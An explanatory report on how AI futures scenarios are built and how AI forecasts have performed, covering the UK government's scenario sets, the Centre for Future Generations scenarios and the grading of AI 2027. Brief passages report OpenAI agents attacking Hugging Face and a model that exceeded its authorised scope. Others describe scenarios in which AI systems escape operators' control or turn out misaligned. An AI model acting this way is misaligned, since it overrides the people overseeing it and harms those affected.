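Most of these questions will not have final answers until 2030 or later, but some forecasts have already changed. The superforecasters' average forecast of extinction in the conditional-trees study rose from 0.25% in July 2023 to 0.94% in the first half of 2024. Two people accounted for the whole increase, and the other five who answered again did not change their forecasts.

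In the tournament that led to the adversarial collaboration, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. However, mathematical ability was a weak crux for forecasts of catastrophe. A question about AI solving new mathematical problems scored 0.29% with the concerned group and zero with the sceptics.

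Events in 2026 bear more directly on the METR question. OpenAI's agents showed some of the relevant behaviour when they attacked Hugging Face, but the attack does not establish that a model could replicate itself, fund itself and evade shutdown outside a developer's systems.

The question of whether developers will shut down a system that sought power is closer to a yes. The version in the conditional-trees study counts hacking as power-seeking, and OpenAI has since stopped a training run and shelved a model that did not stay within its authorised scope. A strict judge might still say that neither step counts as disabling a system because it sought power. Even a clear yes would change the forecasts little. In the adversarial collaboration, the median forecast given a yes would have been 30% among concerned participants and 0.2% among sceptics.

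## How scenario sets are built

Ranking the open questions shows which answers matter most, but not which could occur together. Some answers contradict each other, so scenario planners work through the possible combinations and choose a few to describe in detail.

### From nuclear war to oil prices

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, made scenarios a planning tool in the 1950s. He studied nuclear war between nuclear-armed powers, which had never happened, so he had no record to extrapolate from. Instead, he wrote out how a crisis might begin and escalate.

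The oil company Shell did most to bring the method into business. Its planners had sent their first oil-price scenarios to senior executives by mid-1971, according to Harvard Business Review (2013). Around then, Pierre Wack, a former magazine editor who had run planning at Shell's French company, joined them to win the executives' attention. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, note that one scenario anticipated the tripling of oil prices after the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. They add that Shell's later scenarios were perhaps less farsighted but had far more impact, because senior leaders took more ownership of them.

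According to *A perceptive and persistent pioneer*, an article about Wack's work, he thought forecasts were most dangerous because they were usually right. An organisation learns to rely on them, and then they miss a major shift just when it most needs a warning. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) wrote that forecasts had worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but that errors had become more frequent and sometimes dramatic since the early 1970s.

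His remedy was to separate what is already determined from what is uncertain. Burt and Wright, in *Pre-determined elements in the business environment*, report that he used "predetermined elements" to mean events that have already happened but whose effects are still to come. For example, once heavy rain has fallen in the mountains, the plains downstream will flood. McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios* lists four places to look for them: population trends, economic action and reaction, trends that cannot continue, and scheduled events. Everyone who will reach retirement age by 2050 is already alive, so every scenario for that year should include an ageing workforce, however AI develops.

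The first edition of the UK scenarios, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), made a similar separation by listing "more certain" developments that form the background to all its scenarios, such as further improvement in frontier models over the next few years and continued dominance by a few companies. These are less certain than Wack's predetermined elements because they extrapolate trends, whereas his follow from events that have already happened. A data centre under construction today will probably supply computing power in two years, but it is less certain that this power will produce much better models.

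### Two axes and their limits

The best-known way to build scenarios starts with the two most important uncertainties. The planner picks two opposite outcomes for each and combines them into a grid of four futures. With AI progress on one axis and adoption on the other, the grid would pair fast or slow progress with wide or limited adoption. Four futures are few enough to remember, and none is in the middle, so readers can't settle on one as the safe choice.

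The grid works badly when more than two factors matter. On these axes, a boom in which AI makes most workers more productive could fall in the same corner as a recession in which it replaces them. The planner has to ignore the difference or assume that everything else follows from the two axes. Changing one number in a forecast and leaving the rest alone is not enough either. Wack's reason, according to Futurescreening's (2015) summary of research on his private papers, was that no variable in the real world ever moves by itself.

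Adding factors avoids this problem but multiplies the combinations. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, puts the limit for reasoning through them by hand at about four to six factors. It describes a study of EU competition law by Hua and Belfield that reached this limit with five factors, four with three possible values and one with six:

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations

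Hua and Belfield therefore assessed the law against each factor separately. This kept the work manageable, but it can miss interactions between factors. For example, someone who considers only the speed of AI progress might prefer slow progress, but the same person might prefer fast progress if alignment turned out to be easy.

Morphological analysis considers the factors together. The planner lists the possible outcomes of each factor, forms every combination, and removes the implausible ones. Kilian and colleagues used a computerised version with 14 factors and more than 15 million combinations. They surveyed experts about each factor and looked for clusters in the answers, which gave them four scenarios. Convergence Analysis points out that such clusters predict the future only as well as the experts do.

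### The UK government's five scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science combined morphological analysis with workshops when it built its first set in 2023, with help from more than 70 experts. The work had four stages:

1. The team listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that are both highly influential and highly uncertain. The five were capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics.
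2. It described two plausible but extreme outcomes for each in 2030. The Office called this an "unrealistically binary" simplification, which it needed to keep the number of combinations down.
3. Five factors with two outcomes each give 2^5, or 32, combinations. The team tested every outcome against every other and eliminated the incoherent combinations, which left 13. Experts then voted to help choose the five that were most diverse and interesting.
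4. The team wrote a full account of each of the five and put back the detail it had removed in the second stage.

The experts were not judging which futures were most likely, so even if three of the five scenarios had been grim, that would have been weak evidence about the chance of a grim future.

For the June 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science made labour displacement a sixth critical uncertainty, separate from adoption, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with its effect on jobs. It also replaced the two extremes with a scale from 1 to 5. The scores are relative to what is plausible by 2030, so a 1 for capability still means systems substantially better than today's, and a 1 for adoption still means widespread use.

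The five new scenarios follow three paths for AI capability. In the first, progress slows and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. In the second, progress continues and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In the third, progress accelerates and AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
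|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score can describe a bad outcome. For labour displacement, 5 means that AI mainly replaces workers. The Office gives Slow Burn a 3 for access in the scenario itself but a 2 in an annex.

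Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same level of AI capability but differ widely in other respects. In Slow Burn, firms give AI little autonomy, few people lose their jobs, and defences against misuse mostly hold. In Open Frontier, open-weight systems nearly catch up with closed ones. Businesses adapt them cheaply, but criminals and hostile states use them too, and AI systems that have escaped their operators' control sometimes cause damage on their own.

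A grid of AI progress and adoption would merge two scenarios, the boom of Augmented Growth and the recession of Transformation Economy. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, partly because computing power is scarce, and unemployment remains stable. In Transformation Economy, firms automate many jobs that people can do remotely, and only half of the displaced workers find new ones. Falling wages then reduce consumer demand, while much of the profit goes to AI companies overseas.

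*AI Assisted Scenario Building for Sustainable Development* (Carlsen, 2024) describes how to measure the differences among scenarios in a set by calculating a distance between each pair. A simple version for the UK set adds up the differences between two scenarios across the six scores, for a maximum possible distance of 24. Slow Burn and Take-Off are furthest apart, at 17, and Transformation Economy and Take-Off are closest, at 8. By this measure no two scenarios are near-duplicates, though it gives a one-point difference the same weight on every scale.

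The table also shows two gaps in the set. First, wherever capability is 3 or more, adoption is at least 4, so no scenario has highly capable AI that firms are slow to use. Many economists expect something like this future, and the Office acknowledges that it is possible. Second, the only scenario with very fast progress, Take-Off, also has the worst security score. A policy that failed in Take-Off might have failed because AI improved too quickly or because it escaped human control, and no scenario in the set separates these two causes. A department could fill either gap by writing a sixth scenario.

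### Checking whether two factors fit together

The annexes to the 2026 edition describe how each critical uncertainty affects the others. They contain enough to check adoption against labour displacement, using only the extremes:

| | Little displacement | Much displacement |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited adoption** | Plausible: few firms rely on AI, so few replace staff | Implausible: AI cannot replace many workers in firms that barely use it |
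| **Wide adoption** | Plausible: AI mostly helps workers and creates new roles | Plausible: AI mostly does the work instead of people |

Six factors with two outcomes each give 64 combinations. Ruling out one pairing of outcomes from two factors removes a quarter of them, leaving 48. Ruling out another pairing, from two different factors, would leave 36. A mistake in one of these judgements can eliminate a future that deserved attention.

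This exclusion is reasonable but not certain. The Government Office for Science notes that uneven adoption could still cause significant displacement, for example if a few large sectors automated heavily while the rest of the economy changed little. A finance ministry planner might accept the exclusion, but a planner for a city with many call centres should probably keep the combination.

Checking pairs can also miss problems that involve several factors. Weak capability, poor security and low international cooperation would each make wide adoption somewhat less likely, but together they might make it very implausible. Cross-impact balance analysis accounts for this by scoring each influence and adding up the scores. Suppose each of these three conditions counts as −1 for wide adoption and easy access to AI counts as +1. The total is −2, so a future with all four conditions and wide adoption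 would not be stable, because the other factors would push adoption down.

The Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025) applies this method to the state of the world in 2040. Its 11 factors have 45 possible states in total, which produce 4.05 million combinations, and very few of these are stable. Software can add up the scores, but people still have to supply them. Stability is also a demanding test for a period of rapid change, because a combination that could not last for decades might still last five years, long enough to make a plan fail.

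### Why the UK set leaves out UK policy

Both editions leave out new UK policy, a design the first edition calls "policy off", so that departments can test policies against the scenarios. If a scenario already included a large retraining programme, a department could not use it to find out what would happen without one.

This rule makes the scenarios bleaker than a forecast would be. The first edition left out any largely benign future because most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would require government action. It also described government inaction before 2030 as implausible. The 2026 edition added the Augmented Growth scenario partly to balance risks with opportunities.

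The scenarios still include decisions by other governments. In Take-Off, for example, the leading American companies have merged into a public-private partnership and China has nationalised its AI sector. The rule therefore matters most where the UK has most control. British policy could greatly change AI adoption in hospitals or support for displaced workers, but would have much less effect on whether the United States and China race each other.

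### Five scenarios with two endings each

*The future of AI* (2025), by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes five scenarios year by year: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. Each has two possible endings. It sorts the scenarios for readers by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or several competitors control development. These two distinctions allow only four combinations, so the fifth scenario must depend on something else.

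The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and dropped those that were mainly causes or consequences of the others, leaving nine for the full method. For example, it treated job losses as a consequence of how autonomous AI becomes, whereas the UK government made them a critical uncertainty. Either choice can be sensible, because an employment ministry needs to vary job losses directly, while someone studying an arms race may not need to.

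Each of the nine factors has a yes-or-no answer, which gives 2^9, or 512, combinations. The Centre describes four exclusions that would together leave 210. One follows largely from the Centre's definitions. A "clear front-runner" is a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors, and a "narrow US lead" means that the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. An American company therefore cannot be a clear front-runner when the US lead is narrow. An international consortium could be, with American and Chinese developers close together behind it, so the Centre rules out a clear front-runner with a narrow US lead only when there is no multilateral agreement on AI safety.

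The Centre also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. It did so because it thought misuse mattered more for policy and wanted to limit the number of scenarios, not because it considered these futures inconsistent or unlikely, so their absence from the set is not evidence against them. Reducing the remaining combinations to about ten stories also took judgement, and expert reviewers changed some of the results. The Centre first assumed that an AI arms race would end in acute conflict, then added a second ending with a long stand-off.

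Plateau shows how the branches work. By 2027 progress has slowed, and a fictional company bets on a training run with five times more computing power than any public model has used. In one ending, the new system is only slightly better. AI shares collapse, but cheap, modest AI tools spread widely. In the other, the bet succeeds, and a competitor publishes a model of similar ability. Outsiders remove its safeguards, and a wave of cyberattacks follows. The two endings share the same history until the training run finishes, so a reader can see which result separates them and what a government could usefully have prepared.

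### One path in detail

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a single course of events almost month by month. A fictional American company uses AI to automate more and more of its AI research, while China tries to catch up. Late in 2027, the company finds signs that its newest system is misaligned, and a committee must decide whether to keep using it. The story has one ending for each decision. Unlike the UK scenarios, it was an attempt at prediction, so readers can compare its dates with actual events.

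Writers who describe a single path have to explain how each development leads to the next. If they define a scenario by a set of scores instead, they can combine rapid progress with poor security without explaining who ignored which warning. In a month-by-month account, a critic can dispute one step, such as how much AI would speed up research, and work out how the rest of the story would change.

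However, each added detail makes the whole story less likely, even if it makes the story more convincing. If a path has ten steps and each has an 80% chance given the steps before it, the chance that all ten happen is:

0.8^10 ≈ 11%

A reader who finds every step of a scenario believable may still become far too confident that events will follow that path. A plan written only for that path could also fail if events took one of the many others.

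The three forms suit different uses. The UK set gives many departments a common starting point that they can adapt. For example, the Department of Health and Social Care used only the three scenarios with advanced AI and treated high capability as given, which saved effort but meant it did not test for a slowdown. The Centre's branches are better for finding the events and decisions that lead from a common past to different futures. A single detailed path is best for examining how one mechanism, such as research feedback, might work in practice.

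### Branches that depend on choices

The branch in Plateau depends on how well a larger training run works, which nobody in the story controls, while the branch in *AI 2027* depends on a decision. A scenario can include both kinds of branch, but planners need to handle them differently because people can influence a decision and sometimes reverse it. Convergence Analysis adds that one actor may be able to influence what another has to take as fixed.

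OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September, it paused most work in which its most capable models use tools. A pause is one of several options OpenAI can compare, and an outside event for a British official, although the UK might influence it through testing or diplomacy. The official's scenarios should therefore include futures with and without further pauses, while OpenAI should ask what would follow from each of its options in each scenario.

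A planner should also record what would lead to the decision and how long the effect would last. OpenAI's pauses followed security failures, so a scenario with frequent pauses and an excellent safety record would need another explanation, such as a new law. In Slow Burn, progress slows because of limits on computing power, data and current designs, which could take years to overcome, whereas a company can end a voluntary pause within days. Both slowdowns might look the same on a chart of AI capability for a few months, but only the technical limits would justify planning for a decade of slow progress.

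In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The talks make a more cooperative branch easier to imagine, but there is not yet a multilateral safety agreement as the Centre for Future Generations defines it. That would require at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the EU, to make binding commitments to restrict the development of certain AI models. A planner could add an intermediate outcome in which the two powers share information about accidents but continue to compete.

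### Forecasts that change what happens

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If a government reads that an arms race is inevitable, it may start spending on one, and its rival may respond. A warning can have the opposite effect by prompting precautions that prevent the harm.

Suppose a respected group estimates a 40% chance of a serious AI accident if nobody reacts to its forecast. Suppose also that each ten percentage points of published risk would prompt enough precautions to lower the true chance by five. If the group publishes 40%, the true chance falls to 20%, and the forecast is too high because people believed it. To allow for the reaction, the group needs a figure f that remains correct after publication:

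f = 40 − 0.5f, so f ≈ 27%

Forecasters can seldom do this calculation because they rarely know how strongly people will react to a forecast. They can instead give two conditional forecasts, such as the chance of an accident if developers take no further precautions and the chance if they do. Readers can then respond to the first forecast without making it wrong.

### Whether to attach probabilities

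The Government Office for Science treats the likelihood of its scenarios as out of scope. The Centre for Future Generations considered adding probabilities but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that could lead to it. Officials who saw 60% beside one scenario and 5% beside another might prepare only for the first. Under deep uncertainty, probabilities would also imply more knowledge than anyone has.

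Another, more technical objection is that the probabilities of the five UK scenarios need not add up to 100%, because the scenarios can overlap, the world can move from one to another, and many possible futures resemble none of them. A detailed scenario is also almost certain to get something wrong, so the probability that it happens exactly as written is close to zero.

The argument for assigning probabilities to scenarios applies when a plan does well in some and badly in others. Convergence Analysis says that planners then have to decide which group is likelier. If nobody gives them probabilities, they will probably use their own without saying so, and they can easily assume that five scenarios listed side by side are equally likely.

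A rough range of probabilities can be enough to make a decision. Suppose a precaution costs £1 billion and would prevent a £20 billion loss, but only in Take-Off. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of Take-Off is above 5%. Officials whose estimates range from 10% to 30% can agree to buy it without settling their differences. If their estimates range from 1% to 30%, the disagreement is worth investigating because it affects the decision.

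The technical objection is weaker for simple, separate categories than for full scenarios. Karger and colleagues asked economists which of three descriptions of AI capability in 2030 experts would judge the closest match, so that the answers could add up to 100%. A planner could do the same with the UK's three capability trajectories and leave the five full scenarios without numbers. Figures for effects such as unemployment would need more care because the UK scenarios leave out new British policy. Any probability for them would have to assume that the government does nothing new before 2030, which the government itself considers implausible.

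## How well scenarios and forecasts have performed

Few forecasts about AI are old enough to check, and Sarma and colleagues count this shortage among the field's main weaknesses. Without known outcomes, nobody can tell whether events that a forecaster calls 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. The record so far runs from roughly 2021 to 2026 and covers the technology much more than its effects on society.

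### *AI 2027* after one year

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it gives dates and quantities. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. It estimates the pace of progress on each quantity relative to the scenario, and puts the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
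|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The least accurate forecast in the table is the one for the software test. The best score was already about 72% when the scenario came out, and it rose by only 2.5 points instead of the expected 13.

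The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where events were mostly on schedule. The Project averaged within each category first so that computing power wouldn't dominate, which gave 58% to 66%. That is sensible, but averaging all 15 predictions directly is also reasonable, and it gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The grade for time horizons is even less settled because it depends on the baseline. The 80% horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' corrected 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error. The corrected model is the fairer test of the authors' understanding, but anyone who made plans from the scenario had only the published curve.

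The scenario also overestimated how much AI was speeding up software research, partly because its starting point was wrong. It came out before METR's trial, in which developers took longer with AI. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said its estimate of the speed-up in late 2025 was about the same as its earlier estimate for early 2025.

The authors then used the grade to adjust their dates. In the scenario, the takeoff lasts from the beginning to the end of 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would last from month 32 to month 51, or late 2027 to mid-2029. They moved this to mid-2028 to mid-2030 because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly. This method assumes that events will follow the scenario, but later. If research feedback turned out to be too weak to sustain an acceleration, the takeoff would never happen.

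### Grades that changed within the year

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% in his own forecast. Some of the increase may be because the update dropped old predictions from the evaluation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the worst misses.

The clearest failures by then concerned people and governments. The largest error in *AI 2027* was about public attention to AI, although its authors wondered whether they had picked a poor survey to measure it. The scenario also has China merging its AI projects by mid-2026 and the leading American company protecting itself against criminal hackers and disloyal staff. The authors saw no sign of the merger and did not think that Anthropic or OpenAI had reached that level of security. They did better on the gap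 between the best American and Chinese models, predicting six months when the measured gap was about four.

An interim grade of a forecast can be out of date within a few months when the quantity grows as quickly as AI revenue has. In mid-2026, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) assessed the 2024 forecasts of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It found AI revenue well behind his sketch of about $100 billion a year, with Anthropic at $19 billion to $20 billion. In August, Reuters reported, citing a source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. That figure also exceeds the $55 billion that *AI 2027* gave its leading company for 2026.

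The authors' forecasts have also changed a good deal. The table gives Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI.

| When he made the forecast | Median date |
|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) give the April figures in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They had moved their dates later during 2025, so they have revised in both directions. Still, Kokotajlo's median came two years closer in about eight months.

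A larger revision followed in November. METR had found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and it guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted this as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, reached five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The term means a system that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers.

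The two findings are compatible, because the scenario can be behind schedule on an average of many measures and ahead on this one. METR's estimate is also very uncertain. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi called the move towards earlier dates broadly right but put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting, but also thought forecasters should have made many of these revisions months earlier, which would mean the November report revealed their slow updating as much as a change in the world.

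### A scenario from 2021

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster rests largely on "What 2026 Looks Like", a 2021 blog post that describes the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises the post as almost entirely right but lists a few errors. The post predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not appear. It also predicted two events too late, although Kokotajlo is known for expecting rapid progress. It expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022.

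The praise comes from Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, so it is not an independent assessment. The post is also famous because it did well, and so many people have published predictions about AI that some would look good five years later by luck. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several failed predictions, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 and an OpenAI researcher's 60% chance that a model would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. A fair test would involve choosing the forecasts before anyone knew the results and comparing each with what a well-informed reader would have expected at the time.

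### What the UK government changed

A scenario set without probabilities can't be graded in this way. The UK scenarios would fail only if the world of 2030 resembled none of them, or if they led departments to overlook something important. The changes between the 2023 and 2026 sets are still informative. An annex by the Government Office for Science matches old scenarios to new ones:

| 2023 scenario | 2026 successor | Changes in score |
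|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Access from 1 to 2, adoption from 2 to 1 |
| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | Capability from 3 to 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption from 3 to 5 |
| AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | Safety from 4 to 1, global cooperation from 2 to 1 |

The Office dropped the idea that AI might conclusively disappoint, because firms could keep finding new uses for existing systems even if progress slowed. It lowered capability in Open Frontier to make the scenario describe a slowdown. It merged another scenario about unpredictable AI into Take-Off because the two overlapped, and raised adoption in Transformation Economy because widespread job losses would require many firms to use AI.

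Most of these changes fix problems within the stories rather than correct failed predictions. The change to the adoption score shows this most clearly, because the first edition had combined mass displacement with only moderate adoption. More than 70 experts and a formal check of the combinations had missed this problem. The scores also don't measure how far AI has progressed since 2023, because each edition scores its futures relative to the time of writing.

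The Office revised the first set because AI capability, investment, adoption and geopolitics had all changed a great deal. ChatGPT, for example, went from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025. The first set became public only in April 2025, so outside readers had 14 months to use it before the Office replaced it.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasters with a strong general record have underestimated AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about threats to humanity and about nearer events. The Institute's 2025 assessment covered four AI results that were known by then: three benchmark scores and the gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts had given these results a 24.6% chance and the superforecasters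 9.7%. For the gold medal alone, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

The four results come from the same three years, and one surprise in AI progress could produce all of them, so they are not independent tests. The Institute's newer expert panel can't yet add much evidence because many of its forecasts are for 2030 or 2040, but its forecast for time horizons already looks slow compared with recent trends.

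Forecasters who follow AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, most of whom heard about the survey through a newsletter or social media. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Value shown to forecasters | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
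| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

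The benchmark forecasts were mostly accurate, but the revenue forecast was about half the actual figure, and the forecast of public concern was three times too high. *AI 2027* also overestimated public attention. People who spend much of their time thinking about AI may tend to overestimate how much attention the public pays to it.

Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. The $4.7 billion total included an August number for OpenAI, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, but it grew 4.8-fold. With the correct starting figure, 3.4-fold growth would have given about $22 billion, closing only 40% of the gap between forecast and actual revenue.

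Forecasts from models can be much less accurate than forecasts from people. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, an influential 2020 attempt to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, was close on spending and the price of computing. But it assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, and they improved by about 200%, according to a retrospective by Alexander that a reader quotes under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a factor of 3.7 and 200% a year to a factor of 243. Cotra had based her rate mainly on a study of one image-recognition task that was already easy and left little room for improvement. She had also said it was the input she was least sure about.

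### Why a good year proves little about 2050

In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later made about equally accurate forecasts for 2025. Those who expected them later did slightly better, but the difference could be chance. The tournament gave a similar result over three years. Accuracy on the resolved questions had no clear relationship to views on the risk of extinction.

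This is less odd than it sounds. Two forecasters can expect the same benchmark scores and disagree completely about what the scores will do to research, jobs or growth. Suppose one theory of the long run gave the 2025 results a 70% chance and its rival gave them 60%. A planner who began with even odds should now give the first theory:

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.6) ≈ 54%

The results would settle which theory is right only if they were much more likely under one than the other. Early progress seldom distinguishes the two theories this clearly, because a path that fades and a path that explodes can be only a few months apart after two years, as the growth models showed.

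Some long-run claims have no interim results to check. A reader of the *AI 2027* grading pointed out that claims about benchmarks and revenue get precise marks while claims about alignment don't, because nobody can confirm whether a model was aligned until something goes wrong. A forecaster's near-term accuracy is a good reason to trust their forecast of next year's software scores, but a weak reason to trust their view of the economy in 2050.

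### How detail and lists distort probabilities

Scenario writers have too little data, and they also face a psychological problem called the conjunction error. People often judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone when the combination makes a sensible story, although it can never be more likely.

In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested whether adding detail to a scenario makes it seem more likely. Their subjects were 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average estimate was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations, and their average was 0.47%. The second scenario can't be more likely than the first,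 because it is one way the first could happen. But the invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to imagine.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives a month-by-month account of AI. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, said on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that it is worth working through specific hypotheses even when a particular one is unlikely. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. The addition suggests that many readers had taken the story's date as the forecast.

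Listing possibilities separately causes a different error. In an experiment that Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, students estimated, on average, that 58% of deaths have natural causes. Other students gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and these added up to 73%, even though the categories cover exactly the same deaths. This is called the unpacking effect, and it happens because naming the parts brings to mind cases that the broad label doesn't.

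Considering scenarios one at a time can lead people to assign them probabilities that are too high in total. Officials at an AI workshop might give "progress slows before 2030" a 25% chance, then separately consider a slowdown caused by a chip shortage, a shortage of data, a new law or a financial crash. Their four estimates can easily add up to 40%. Philip Tetlock found a similar effect in his long study of political experts. After working through scenarios for a country's future, experts gave the possible outcomes probabilities that added up to much more than 100%. The effect was stronger among open-minded experts, who were otherwise the better forecasters.

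A simple partial remedy is for a facilitator to ask for the probability of the broad category first, then divide it among the branches and require the parts to add up to the whole. Branches nobody thought of also need a share, or their probability will go to the named ones.

### Whether scenarios improve judgement

Scenario planners know about these errors, and some use them. Most people are overconfident and give ranges that are too narrow when they estimate uncertain quantities. In experiments published in 1993, Paul Schoemaker found that scenarios could widen the ranges business students gave. He argued that scenarios work by using one bias to offset another. People tend to ignore unfamiliar futures, but a vivid story makes such a future seem likelier than it should.

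Widening a forecaster's ranges helps only if they were too narrow. It improves forecasts when someone's 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time, but makes them worse when the ranges already contain it 90% of the time.

Students have little at stake in such estimates, so experiments with professionals are more relevant. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) asked transport experts to judge long-range infrastructure investments before and after using scenarios. The experts favoured an investment more when it did well in the scenario they had just considered and less when it did badly, but they did not become generally more or less confident. After working through several scenarios, they tended to prefer more flexible options. This is some evidence that scenarios affect real judgements. It also suggests that using only one scenario is risky, because whoever chooses it can influence the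 decision.

The wider literature gives only modest support for scenario planning. A 2023 "review of reviews" by Cordova-Pozo and Rouwette in *Futures* found that evidence on its effectiveness remains limited. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, call the evidence that it counters biases such as tunnel vision "mixed".

Abdelwahed and colleagues also checked a scenario set against history. Their software generates every outcome that a model of a subject can reach within five events. Starting from relations among six countries on 1 January 2021, it put five of the 15 possible pairs at war in its scenarios, including all three pairs that had gone to war by 2026. Five pairs picked at random would include all three only about 2% of the time. The scenarios from a similar exercise on shipping included the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the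 Red Sea, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024.

However, the researchers built the model after the wars had started, and even without software an analyst in 2021 would have named some of the hostile pairs. A stricter test would freeze the model now and check it in 2031. It would also limit the number of scenarios, because a set that contains every possible future will always include the one that happens, but it won't help a planner.

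### Decisions, the untested part

Nobody appears to have tested the most important claim about scenarios, that organisations which plan with them make better decisions. The usual evidence is Shell, whose managers had thought about an oil shock before the embargo of 1973, but one company's success can't show what the same managers would have done without scenarios. The Government Office for Science reports that departments use its AI scenarios widely and keep asking for them, which suggests that officials find them helpful but not that the scenarios improve policy.

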